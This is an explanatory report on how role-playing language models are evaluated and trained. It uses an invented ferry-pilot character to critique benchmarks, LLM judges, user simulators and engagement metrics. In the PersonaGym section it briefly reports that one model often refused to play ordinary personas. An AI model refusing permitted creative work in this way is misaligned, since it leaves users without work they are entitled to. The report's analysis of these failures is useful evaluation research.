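# Evaluating Language Models at Role-Playing and Improving Them with User Feedback

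## Role-playing by language models and what a good performance means

A role-playing agent is a language model set up to speak and act as a given character, such as a detective in a game, a queen from history, or a companion the user invented. Developers find these agents difficult to improve because two competent readers can disagree, both for sound reasons, about whether a reply is good, which rarely happens with answers to arithmetic problems.

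An invented example makes the difficulty easier to see. It begins with a character card, the text that tells the model who the character is, how she speaks and where the story starts:

> Berit Aune, 58, pilots the only ferry across a northern fjord. She speaks little, in short sentences, mostly about the weather and the boat. She is proud, and kinder than she sounds. Her brother Nils drowned on this crossing nine winters ago, and she does not talk about him with passengers. She does not know that tonight's passenger is an inspector who has come to close the ferry. The scene is the last crossing of the day, with fog coming in.

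The user, playing the passenger, writes that they sit down on the bench by the wheel, then asks, "They told me at the inn about your brother. What was he like?"

One model might answer: "'Bench is wet.' She keeps her eyes on the fog. You get up, ashamed, and go out to the rail." Another might answer: "She looks at you for a long while. 'Nils. He sang on every crossing, badly, and I have missed it for nine winters. You're the first who ever asked. Stay aboard when we land, and I'll tell you the rest?'"

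Most people who have just read the card will call the confiding reply out of character, meaning that Berit, as described, would not give it. Many of them would still prefer it to the curt one.

### What the model receives at each turn

Each time the user sends a message, the app assembles one long text for the model to continue, because the model retains nothing about Berit between messages. The text usually opens with a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions (write in the third person, keep to two paragraphs, decline certain requests). The card follows, then the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message. In *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play in simulated story worlds, the software likewise places a character's card word for word in every prompt for that character. To turn Berit into a detective, the app swaps the card and leaves the model unchanged.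 *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found this to be the predominant method and attributed its appeal to simplicity and effectiveness, since it needs no training.

For long stories, some systems also store the character's memories outside the prompt and insert only those relevant to the current moment. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) traces this technique through several recent designs.

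Character cards have become much more detailed. In Persona-Chat, a dataset from 2018, a persona was a few sentences such as "I am not a social person" (quoted in *The Oscars of AI Theater*, a survey by Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The 300 cards prepared for *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) have separate fields for identity, personality, speaking style, likes and dislikes, background, current scene, example dialogue and guidelines for the interaction. The cards in *ANIMASK* go further, with rules of the form "when this happens, the character does that", skills the character lacks, and a list of facts the character does not know.

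Berit's card identifies the passenger as an inspector, but the model must play Berit as someone who doesn't know this. Actors do this easily, but a language model has the secret in its prompt at every turn, in the same text as everything Berit is free to mention.

### Who uses role-playing agents

*ArcANE* (2026), which tests whether agents stay in character at the right point of a story, lists interactive fiction, game characters, emotional companions and personalised assistants among the uses of role-playing. Wang and colleagues add tutoring and virtual presenters. Chen and colleagues note that people also ask models to play film stars or their own relatives.

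The best recent figures on scale come from the bankruptcy case of Character.ai, an app on which people chat with AI characters. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, quotes a sworn declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams, that about 12 million people used the app each month and active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. It is unclear from the declaration whether these numbers date from before or after the company shut users under 18 out of open-ended chats, a change that began in October 2025. The app will probably survive. According to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a buyer has bid over $32 million and intends to keep it running, subject to the court's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

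*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) looks beyond a single company's app by analysing traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. Among open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) during the second half of 2025. The paper attributes this partly to looser content filters. Across all models, nearly 60% of role-play tokens were labelled "roleplaying games", 15.6% "writers resources" and 15.4% "adult".

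These are shares of text on one platform, so a few people with very long stories can count as much as many people with short ones. The labels are also less precise than the decimals suggest, because an automatic classifier assigned them from at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. In role-play, those characters may well include the system prompt and character card but none of the conversation. Still, the figures make it hard to dismiss role-play as a niche use, and they suggest that much of it is closer to a structured game or a story than to idle chat.

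### Why there is no answer key

Nobody can check Berit's answer the way a program checks the answer to a sum, because many different replies would suit her. "Bench is wet" suits her, and so would a remark about the fog, a flat "No", or a silence in which she turns the wheel a few degrees. The card excludes some replies. The model also has to invent details that aren't on the card, such as Nils's singing, because a Berit who could only repeat her card would be useless as a character.

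When a model plays a character from a book, the line the author wrote is one acceptable reply among many. A test that rewards resemblance to that line will mark down other lines the same author could have written. A conversation with a user also soon reaches situations that the book never covered, where there is no original line to compare against.

Testers have found ways around the problem, each with a drawback. Some narrow the question until it has a correct answer. In LifeChoice, a dataset that Wang and colleagues describe, the model chooses what a character from a novel does at a decisive moment, and testers check the choice against the novel. This gives a definite result but doesn't test how the character sounds. Others score whole replies against a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each, and still others compare two replies and pick the better one. Both of these methods cover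 everything the user would see, but they only work once somebody has decided what "better" means.

### Four meanings of "good"

It can refer to at least four things, and on the ferry they come apart.

The most obvious criterion is fidelity to the character, meaning whether Berit, as the card describes her, would say this. The curt reply is clearly more faithful. The confiding reply resembles a failure that *ArcANE* calls widely reported, in which agents gradually drift from the persona and produce generic responses although the context is still intact. Without the name Nils, the confiding reply could come from any warm and obliging character, which is roughly how a general-purpose assistant talks. Chen and colleagues give the sharpest example of the conflict between assistant and actor, which is that a model playing the user's enemy plays the part worse the more helpful it is. Still, the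 card calls Berit kinder than she sounds, and a reader could argue that fog, the last crossing and a direct question might lead her to confide, though that reader would probably want it to take longer than one message.

A reply can also be judged on whether it contains errors, meaning faults that would be faults for any character, such as forgetting that the boat is in the middle of the fjord or repeating a sentence from three messages ago. The curt reply is faithful but contains an error, because its last sentence makes the passenger stand up, feel ashamed and walk away, and those decisions belong to the user. The reviewers who checked the cards for *Beyond Borrowed Histories* looked for what they call "user-agency violations", along with contradictions in the scene and leftover editing instructions, since a fault in the card can easily cause a fault in the reply. The confiding reply is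 unfaithful but has no errors. It gets the brother's name and the nine winters right, and it does not reveal the inspector. Errors and infidelity overlap in places, and a Berit who mentioned the inspection would be guilty of both.

A performance can also be judged by whether it satisfies a particular user, which the card alone can't show. Someone who opened the app after a miserable day may like the confiding reply best, while someone who hoped to earn Berit's trust over several weeks will feel cheated because she told her secret at the first question. Neither is mistaken. Tseng and colleagues usefully distinguish role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalisation, where it belongs to the user and the model adapts to that person's background and history. They note that both can be goals in the same situation. In a companion app they nearly always are, and they can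 conflict even when the user wrote the card. For example, a person may describe a woman who never speaks of her brother and then be delighted when she does.

Engagement, the last of the four, means how many people use a product and how much. It describes users' behaviour, so it can't be judged from a reply alone. It is also only loosely connected with pleasure. After the curt reply, an irritated user may point out that they did not get up, ask for a new version, dislike that one too and ask again. These messages appear in the session log as a burst of activity. The confiding reply ends with an invitation, which may also keep the user typing, but because they are enjoying the scene. If a scene ends so well that the user closes the app satisfied, there are no further messages to record.

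Character.ai shows that heavy use is not reliable evidence of benefit to users. Its users averaged two hours a day, which is unusually high for any app, and Rijo points out that this made the platform attractive to advertisers. Monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to about $2.5 million in August 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that over the same period the company faced several lawsuits from families who claimed that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. These allegations do not establish how the app affected users in general, but average time spent doesn't distinguish people enjoying a long story from people in trouble. Heavy use did not make the company profitable either, since it was losing roughly $8–9 million a month.

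Chen and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough for role-playing because the task has many facets. The ferry example suggests a stronger reason. If a model becomes more pleasing but less faithful, its average score across these facets can stay the same.

### The basic terms of training and testing

A language model is first trained on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. Unlike a card, which affects the model only while it is in the prompt, fine-tuning affects every later conversation. If a model makes taciturn characters, such as a ferry pilot, talk too freely about their feelings, a developer might fine-tune it on several thousand dialogues in which such characters stay taciturn.

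Choosing between replies is quicker than writing good examples. A preference pair consists of two replies to the same conversation, with a label marking the better one. Berit's two replies become a preference pair once somebody picks one. Developers can use many such pairs to train a reward model, which predicts how good a reply is and gives it a numerical score, even if no person has read that reply. Reward models can also learn from user signals, which are actions that may show how satisfied users are, such as giving a thumbs-up, asking for a new version of a reply or sending another message.

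Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train the role-playing model. The role-playing model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the role-playing model's weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many rounds of this can change the model's manner considerably without anyone writing ideal answers. The role-playing model also learns the reward model's mistakes.

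Which reply is labelled better therefore depends on who or what supplies the labels. A reader who can consult the card will probably prefer the curt reply, or at least its first two sentences. The user who had the miserable day will choose the confiding one. A program that labels as "better" whichever reply drew another message could favour either, and might favour the curt reply because it annoyed people into correcting it. All three procedures produce preference pairs in the same format, and the finished data doesn't show which meaning of "good" was used.

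Developers also need to know whether the training worked. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' replies, usually from the character card, the conversation and a rubric. It is fast and cheap, and Tseng and colleagues were already describing the use of strong models as evaluators as a de facto standard in 2024. Testers have to check separately how well its verdicts match people's. A judge can use the card to try to assess fidelity to the character, but it has much less evidence of whether a particular user was happy with the conversation.

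In an A/B test, the company randomly gives some users the old model and others the new one, then compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck comes from the model and not from the kind of people who tried it. But the easiest things for the company to count are messages, minutes and return visits, which all measure engagement. A new version in which Berit confides in every passenger could easily win such a test even if every reader who has the card rated it lower.

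## Fixed test items: knowledge, personality and style

The simplest way to compare two role-playing models is to give both the same prepared item and score their responses. Nobody has to hold a conversation, the test is easy to repeat, and neither model can benefit from an easier conversation partner. Researchers have published many such tests since 2023. The tests differ mainly in how freely the model can answer, from picking one of four options to writing a full reply, and freer answers are harder to score.

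### What the model knows about the character

A model can't play Leonardo da Vinci convincingly if it has his life wrong. To test this kind of knowledge separately, Shen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *RoleEval*, wrote 6,000 multiple-choice questions, in parallel Chinese and English versions, about 300 real and fictional characters. Of these, 200 are known internationally and 100 mainly in China. The question writers took facts from online encyclopedias and attached a link to the passage behind each question. Every character has 17 questions on plain facts and 3 that require combining several facts. In one sample item, the model must pick which of four events happened before Donald Trump invested in a football team, the New Jersey Generals. (The answer is the completion of the Hyatt Hotel.)

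The model answers with a single letter, so a program can score the test, and blind guessing would get 25%. The published results are for models from 2023, so the ranking is out of date, but they show that a model's accuracy on questions about a character can depend on the language the user writes in. On characters known mainly in China, the Chinese model Qwen-72B got 66.2% right in Chinese but only 50.3% on the same questions in English. GPT-4's scores differed much less (62.75% and 60.3%).

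Shen and colleagues also kept a character's questions only if GPT-4 got between 30% and 90% of them right, GPT-3.5 got at most 80%, and GPT-4 led by at least 15 percentage points. This made the questions good at separating models, but GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 is partly a result of how the questions were selected.

Such a test is no use for Berit, the ferry pilot, because no encyclopedia has an entry on her and the information the model needs is on the card. Fame can also distort tests of other abilities, since a model that recognises a name can rely on its training data instead of the card. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, study this bias with anonymous versions of role-play tests and report that characters' names act as cues.

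### Personality by interview

Psychologists measure personality with scales, which are lists of short statements that people rate as true or false of themselves. The widely used Big Five Inventory, for example, includes "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences", which counts towards the trait openness. Role-playing agents give unstable answers to these scales. *LMLPA* (Zheng et al., 2025) reversed the order of the answer options and found that the two sets of answers agreed at only 0.401, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most characters would also not fill in a form, so the instruction to do it competes with the card.

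*INCHARACTER* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the form with an interview. A language model turns each statement into an open question ("Do you value artistic, aesthetic experiences?"), and a person checks the wording. The agent answers each question in a fresh conversation, so earlier answers can't influence later ones. A second model then scores the answers, either one at a time or all those on a trait together, roughly as a clinician would. In the paper's illustration, an agent playing Zhong Li, an elegant, mysterious video game character, chooses "strongly disagree" on the form but talks at length in the interview about how art lets people feel more deeply.

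To check the interview scores, Wang, Xiao and colleagues collected personality labels for 32 well-known characters on 14 scales, from a website where fans vote on characters' personalities and from annotators who knew the characters. The best agents, built on models that are now outdated, matched these labels with an accuracy of up to 80.7%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a trait counts as matched if the agent and the character fall on the same side of the midpoint, which would happen about half the time by chance. The score also leaves out traits on which the character is near the midpoint.

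Two very different characters can also have the same personality profile. Berit and a sulky teenager, for example, might both score as introverted and disagreeable. *CHARACTERBENCH* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out personality scales, partly because they require a very well-rounded description of each character. Nothing on Berit's card indicates whether she likes art, so any "correct" answer to a question about art would be a guess.

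### Reference answers and trained scorers

Style is harder to test with one correct answer. In *RoleLLM*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer everyday requests in the voices of 100 characters, most of them from film and television scripts, and used its answers as references. In one item, the model has to answer as Hannibal Lecter and count the entries in a list of three fruits. The reference answer begins "Three, my dear" and then compliments the selection. GPT-3.5 wrote other items about events in each character's script.

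The score is Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference for Berit is "Bench is wet" and a model writes "The bench is wet tonight". The shared sequence has three words, which is all of the reference and three-fifths of the reply. Combining the two proportions in the usual way gives 2 × (1 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75. A model that writes "Fog's coming in" gets 0, although that reply would suit Berit just as well.

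The 2023 results show how misleading this can be. Character.ai's model had a higher average Rouge-L score in English (39.3) than RoleLLaMA-7B (36.2), a small model that Wang, Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned for role-play. Human raters ranked the two in the opposite order, preferring RoleLLaMA-7B's reply in 52.0% of comparisons and Character.ai's in 30.2%. The reference answers were also imperfect. Expert annotators judged that 77% of a sample correctly and elegantly embodied the character.

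A test doesn't need a reference answer if something else can judge the reply. *CharacterEval* (Tu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,785 dialogues involving 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts, which GPT-4 extracted and people checked. In this fixed-history test, every model writes the character's next line in the same prewritten dialogues, and the prewritten history can bias the comparison. The test portion has 4,564 examples, according to *CPO* (2025), a later study of training methods that uses CharacterEval.

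Tu and colleagues then trained a model, CharacterRM, on human ratings to score replies on metrics including fluency, factual accuracy about the character, and empathy. In 2024, its scores agreed with human ratings more closely than GPT-4's did. Several Chinese models also looked more promising than GPT-4 at Chinese role-play. A trained scorer is cheap to run and consistent, but it was trained on replies from the models of its time, so its scores for much newer models should be checked against human ratings again.

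### The sparsity problem and targeted questions

The reply to an open-ended message often gives a scorer very little evidence, a problem Zhou and colleagues call sparsity. In their example, a user remarks, "You must have sacrificed a lot", and the character answers, "Sacrifice? It's all worth it". The answer reveals the character's view of sacrifice, but not whether the character remembers the earlier conversation or knows only what someone of that period could know. A scorer rating this answer on a dozen metrics will have to guess at several of them.

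The CharacterBench test divides 11 qualities into two groups. Some, such as sounding human, show in any reply, so an ordinary message is enough to test them. Memory, knowledge, persona and emotion often do not show in an ordinary reply, so each item testing them includes a question about one particular detail. For example, the user asks a character from 17th-century England whether they are familiar with computers, and a reply that begins "Of course, computers" fails.

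The ferry scene shows how such an item works from card to score. The item is invented, but the procedure is the benchmark's:

1. The tester chooses a quality to measure, here whether the character behaves as the card describes.
2. A language model picks out a relevant detail, called the target: Berit does not talk about her brother with passengers.
3. The model writes a message, in the user's voice, that makes the target matter: "They told me at the inn about your brother. What was he like?" An automatic filter and then a person reject messages that don't fit the conversation.
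4. The message goes at the end of an existing dialogue, and the model under test replies.
5. Two annotators score the reply from 1 to 4 for this quality alone. If they disagree, a third joins them to settle it.
6. The benchmark converts all scores to a five-point scale, because some qualities have two, three or five levels.

Berit's confiding reply would get a low score. The curt one, "Bench is wet", would probably get 4 out of 4, which becomes 5. Its last sentence still makes the passenger stand up and walk out, but that doesn't lower the score because the target concerns Nils. Each targeted question gives a clear result about only one thing, so testers need many of them. CharacterBench has 22,859 scored replies covering 3,956 characters.

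Zhou and colleagues found good evidence that the targets help. They used the human scores to train an automatic judge, and in Chinese its scores correlated with people's at 0.68, where 1 would be perfect. When they trained it without the targets, the correlation fell to 0.51, and for memory it fell from 0.80 to 0.32. They also had ten people chat with ten models for at least 20 turns per conversation and rank the models. CharacterBench's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.73, and CharacterEval's at only 0.21. The gap is large, though the comparison covers only ten models and comes from CharacterBench's own developers.

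Targeted questions may still overstate a model's ability, because they also remind it what the card says. By mentioning the brother, the passenger points the model to the line it has to follow. A harder test might be whether the model brings him up because the scene has turned sad, when the passenger hasn't mentioned him.

### Items that a program can score

*Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) presents RPEval, a test that restricts answers so tightly that no judge is needed. The model receives a character description and one message. Depending on the item, it must name the character's emotion from a list of 13, answer yes or no, or avoid revealing something the character couldn't know. For example, a character named Amy secretly envies every friend who marries. When a friend announces her engagement, the expected answer is the label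 "jealousy" followed by warm congratulations, so the item can separate what Amy feels from what she says.

GPT-4o wrote the characters and scenarios, and anonymous volunteers supplied the expected emotions and decisions. Items were kept only if more than 55% of voters chose the same emotion, or more than 70% gave the same yes-or-no answer. These thresholds and a minimum number of votes cut 18,850 scenarios to 9,018. The filter tends to remove cases on which competent readers disagree, which are often the most interesting ones in role-play. It also lets through some items where voters agreed by chance. Scenarios had about five votes on average, and five people answering yes or no at random would pass the 70% threshold 37.5% of the time.

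The published results cover models from 2024 and are now dated. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 62.24%, GPT-4o 44.41% and the very small Llama 3.2 1B 39.33%. GPT-4o did badly because it stayed within the character's knowledge on only 5.81% of the relevant items. As Ilya Petrov, a Russian monk in the year 1125, it named Christopher Nolan as the director of *Inception*. Llama 3.2 1B replied as if it had never heard of the film, and it passed 48.13% of these items. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can therefore score as well on this test as one that role-plays well.

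The averages give the three kinds of item equal weight, although only 241 of the 9,018 items test whether the model stays within the character's knowledge. If every item counted equally, Gemini's lead over GPT-4o would shrink from about 18 percentage points to about 2. Both weightings are reasonable, because a developer of historical characters would care a lot about the knowledge test, while someone making a dating game might not.

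RPEval and CharacterBench also score immoral characters differently. RPEval's moral items require the model to follow the character's own ethics, so a model playing Detective Simon Hayes, who plants evidence to win cases, should decide as he would. CharacterBench includes a score for keeping good morals even when the profile describes bad ones. If the model playing Hayes refused to plant evidence, it would fail the RPEval item but do well on this CharacterBench score. The CharacterBench average includes this score, so using it to choose a model for crime fiction could partly reward playing criminals badly.

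Characters in apps also need to follow instructions while staying in role. *RoleMRC* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) matches character profiles with questions from a reading-comprehension dataset. The model should answer a question close to the character's expertise if the accompanying text contains the answer. If the question is far from that expertise, the model should stay in character and either decline or attempt an answer. In harder items, the user may insist after a refusal or demand a format such as capital letters, or the system prompt may forbid an answer that the character could have given. For each of the roughly 1,400 test items, GPT-4-turbo gives a yes-or-no judgment on whether the reply did what it should.

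In these tests, GPT-4o was better than the older GPT-3.5 at respecting the limits of the character's knowledge, at style and at formatting. It was worse at prioritizing the system prompt and at handling the insistent user. However, the knowledge test is crude, because it estimates what a character knows from how closely the question's topic resembles the profile. For one business owner, the question furthest from her expertise was how to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, which many business owners can do.

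### Results on newer models

For *PersonaGym*, by Samuel, Zou and colleagues (2024), GPT-4o wrote 200 short personas, chose settings to suit each one and wrote 10,000 questions across five tasks, including explaining an action and speaking in a fitting style. Two LLM judges score each answer from 1 to 5, using a rubric with a sample answer for every score. In the paper's later version, which includes some models from 2025, GPT-4.1 averaged 4.49, the same as LLaMA-3-8b, a much less advanced model. Eight of the ten models scored between 4.36 and 4.51.

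Samuel and colleagues conclude that bigger models aren't necessarily better at playing personas. That may be true, but a test that is too easy would produce the same pattern. The judges can also be generous about style, which was the weakest area for most models. They gave three models' answers as a 22-year-old London writer 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0. People gave the same answers 2.0, 2.0 and 3.0 because the language was too plain for a writer and mostly not British. The test did expose a large failure in Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, which averaged 3.64 because it often refused to play the persona.

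In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reason about the situation and the character's feelings and aims before each reply, which raised its average score on CharacterBench by 4.2%. Their results on CoSER, a test with simulated scenes between several characters, are more useful for comparing newer models with older ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 45.1 out of 100, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 45.5 and GPT-5-Chat 45.9.

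It is hard to believe that role-playing has improved so little, and the scores had plenty of room to rise. Part of the explanation is that the average combines gains and losses. GPT-5-Chat scored about 7 points higher than GPT-4o-mini on story quality, but about 5 points lower on seeming human. Beyond that, either general progress has done little for role-play, or the tests can't detect the improvement. To find out which, people would have to compare old and new models' replies directly. For now, a small difference between two recent models on such a test is a poor reason to choose one over the other.

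### Choosing a format

| Format | Can show | Can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice facts | Whether the model knows a famous character, and in which languages | How the character talks, or anything about invented characters |
| Personality interview | Whether broad traits match readers' view of a well-known character | Small habits, or traits the card leaves open |
| Overlap with a reference answer | Whether fine-tuning has taught the model the style of its examples | Whether a different answer is just as good |
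| Next line, marked by a trained scorer | The general quality of a free reply | Traits the scene doesn't call up |
| Targeted question | Whether one detail of the card survives a direct challenge | Faults elsewhere in the reply, or lapses nobody provoked |
| Yes/no, emotion label or forbidden keyword | Decisions and leaks, cheaply enough to test after every change | Wording, or cases where good readers disagree |
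| Instructions within a role | Whether the operator's rules hold while the model is in character | Whether the scene is enjoyable |
| Generated questions with a rubric | Large failures, such as refusing to play | Fine differences between good models |

Public scores are most useful for ruling models out. If an app's characters are mostly invented, its developers will probably learn more by writing a few targeted questions for each character card and running them on every new version. Adding some ordinary messages would help catch lapses that a pointed question would prevent. But these formats nearly always score a single reply, so a model playing Berit would pass even if it deflected the first question about her brother and gave in at the fourth.

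## Producing whole conversations to score

To test whether Berit gives in at the fourth question about her brother, someone has to ask her four times. People can do this, but they are slow and expensive, and each person asks differently. Most tests therefore use either messages written in advance or a user simulator, a language model that plays the human side of the conversation. The choice affects the scores because Berit's replies depend partly on who is talking to her.

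### Messages written in advance

The method that takes the least work is to write the user's messages once and send them to every model. *RMTBench* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 80 characters in English and Chinese, with 8,156 user messages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and human inspectors checked. Each model writes all of the character's replies, seeing its own earlier replies as it answers each new message, for about 20 rounds. An early mistake therefore stays in the history and can cause others, which can't happen in a fixed-history test.

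Xiang and colleagues based the messages on people's reasons for talking to a character. A user may be curious about the character, want advice from someone with its expertise, try to make it admit that it is an AI, provoke it with insults, or expect it to remember their preferences. In one example, a user who dislikes heat and had a bad time in Melbourne is choosing between Finland, Australia and Egypt for a trip in August. When the user later asks where to go, the model should suggest Finland.

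The drawback is that this user can't react to the character's replies. If the passenger's third message is "Thank you for telling me about him", it makes no sense when Berit has told them nothing. The writer can avoid this by using only messages that suit almost any reply, but then the passenger seems not to be listening. RMTBench's long dialogues probably make the problem worse, because each joins four separately written blocks chosen at random.

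Qwen2.5-Max did best on most measures among the ten models tested, all of which are now dated. The judge was another Qwen model, and several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes both. The judge's choices matched the majority vote of three annotators 78% of the time on a sample of 500 dialogues. That is reassuring about the judge in general, but it doesn't rule out a bias toward Qwen models.

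### A model that asks the questions

*PingPong* (Gusev, 2024) uses a model to play the user, so the user's turns can respond to the character's. Suppose Berit were one of the test's eight characters. The model being tested, called the player, would receive her card. A second model, the interrogator, would receive one of eight situations and nothing about Berit. The two models would then talk for a few rounds. In one of the test's situations, the interrogator has to convince the character that the character is a bot and the interrogator is human.

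Two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, read the finished conversation and score every reply from 1 to 5 for staying in character, entertainment and fluency. They must quote from the conversation and explain their reasoning before giving a score, and they note refusals. The test averages the two judges' scores and marks down models that write unusually long messages, because both people and models tend to overrate long messages. Eight characters in eight situations make 64 conversations, which cost less than $3 per tested model.

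In the first version, one model was both interrogator and judge, so it saw the card. Gusev separated the roles partly because real users often don't know everything on the card. An interrogator that has read how Nils died can ask questions no passenger would think of.

Five annotators rated 250 English and 265 Russian samples to check the judges. The judges' average correlated with the annotators' average at 0.604 in English and 0.612 in Russian. These were respectable results for 2024, but the English correlation for staying in character was only 0.460. The annotators also agreed poorly with one another (0.25 in English and 0.34 in Russian, where 0 is chance), which their average hides. The rated conversations came from the first version, in which the interrogator had seen the card.

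PingPong's conversations are also short. The 64 conversations contain 288 scored replies, an average of 4.5 each, so the test might just catch a Berit who gives in at the fourth question but would miss one who gives in at the tenth. The interrogator writes new questions on every run, which makes memorised answers less useful but also means that two models never face quite the same conversation, and one may get easier questions by luck.

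*DMT-RoleBench* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese-language test, limits this variation. Each of its 996 starting points fixes a role, a topic and a purpose, such as probing the limits of what the character knows. Before every message, the user model narrows the topic and purpose based on the conversation so far. A separate check ends the conversation once it has served its purpose or reached the maximum length.

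Their scoring is unusually strict. A judge labels each reply good or bad on each quality. For most qualities, every reply after the first bad one also counts as bad, since a real user would probably have left. Suppose two Berits each make one mistake in four rounds, one in the second round and the other in the fourth. A simple count gives both 3/4, but the strict rule lowers the score of the one with the earlier mistake to 1/4.

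The rule is sensible for an app, but it makes one of the findings hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues report that every model gets worse as conversations get longer, but on most qualities the rule doesn't allow scores to improve. Even a model whose replies are 95% likely to be good in every round would get through ten rounds without a mistake in only about 60% of conversations (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To show that replies actually get worse, testers would need to measure the share of good replies in each round separately.

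### Scenes with several characters

Games and stories often have more than two speakers. In *CoSER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 29,798 conversations from 771 well-known books and had models re-enact some of them. The tested model gets the setting and the characters' profiles and motives, then plays every character in turn. Other models choose the next speaker and describe the surroundings. According to *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), the scene stops when the model choosing the speakers signals the end or when the scene reaches a limit, such as 18 turns. A judge then compares the result with the book's dialogue, lists flaws, grades each by severity and deducts points.

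Nobody plays a user in these scenes, so the test can't measure whether a model lets a real user make their own decisions. The tested model also plays every character, so a weak model gets weak partners. *PersonaArena* (2026) avoids the second problem by giving the tested model only the main character, while Qwen3-32B plays everyone else in every run.

Later studies have run CoSER with different settings. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) uses 30-turn conversations, with GPT-4o as both partner and judge. *ACTOR* (2026) uses GPT-5.6-Luna as helper and judge, and avoids comparing its scores with the original ones. CoSER scores from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking which models were used as partner, helper, or judge.

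Models may also have been trained on the books. *CharacterBox* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses five existing and five newly written scenes for each of ten famous novels and scripts. A model can't have memorised the new scenes, although it will still have seen the characters in training.

CharacterBox also has a narrator model, which determines the result of each action. In one scene, the Monkey King attacks Red Boy with his cudgel, and the narrator has Red Boy's fire drive him back. It then updates the surroundings and the characters' positions and states of mind. If Berit turned the wheel under such a narrator, she would have to respond to where the boat went. But any mistake the narrator makes also becomes part of the story, and the tested model has to continue from it.

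### Benchmarks made to order

A studio that invents its own characters learns little from a test that uses existing ones, such as the Monkey King. *FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents software that builds a test around any character. The tester supplies a character card and marks each detail on it as public or private. The software then puts the character into one of 6,556 scenes from books, where a director model decides who speaks next or ends the conversation. At each of the new character's turns, two models each write a reply. A judge picks a quality to assess and keeps the better reply.

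FURINA turns these live conversations into a fixed-history test by cutting them off at the character's turns. The tested model writes only the next line.

Wu and colleagues used the software to build a benchmark with 20 characters, half famous and half invented, and 7,181 such turns. A judge compares each reply with one by GPT-4.1. A reply earns 3 points if it is much better, 1 if somewhat better, 0.5 if equal and 0 if worse, and a model's score is its total as a percentage of the maximum. A model that always tied with GPT-4.1 would score about 17 (0.5/3), so the best English score, 43.98 for OpenAI's o3, is well above parity with GPT-4.1 even though it is below 50.

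CoSER-70B, which Wang, Wang and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 70B on their book scenes, had the lowest English score, 9.45. Llama 3.1 70B itself scored 12.34. Yet *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) notes that CoSER-70B ranked first with both the human raters and the LLM judge in CoSER's own evaluation. The two tests define and score good acting differently, so a developer who read only one of them would think the matter more settled than it is.

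FURINA found that reasoning, where a model writes out its thinking before it replies, raised Qwen3-32B's English score from 14.80 to 27.27 but barely changed Claude 4 Sonnet's (36.21 to 36.52). In the Chinese part, all three Qwen3 models also invented facts more often when they reasoned, contradicting what is known about famous characters, or the card or scene for invented ones. For example, a model playing Berit might give a richer answer with reasoning but also mention a sister who isn't on her card.

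The evidence for this is indirect, because a model searched the judge's explanations for words connected with invented facts, and nobody checked every reply against its source. Reasoning may also produce bolder replies, which give the judge more to criticize.

Reasoning also helped more with famous characters than with invented ones. In English, Qwen3-32B scored about 4 points higher on famous characters without reasoning and about 12 points higher with it. Wu and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes the model rely more on what it already knows and less on the card. If the pattern holds for newer models, developers whose characters are mostly invented will probably gain less from reasoning than the overall scores suggest.

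### Do simulated users behave like people?

The best direct comparison of simulated and real users comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 airline and shop problems to the same AI agent. They combined six measures, including wording, reactions to errors and ratings of the agent, into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

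The simulators were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulators also gave more information at once and complained less. The agent solved 63.6% of the problems with people but up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

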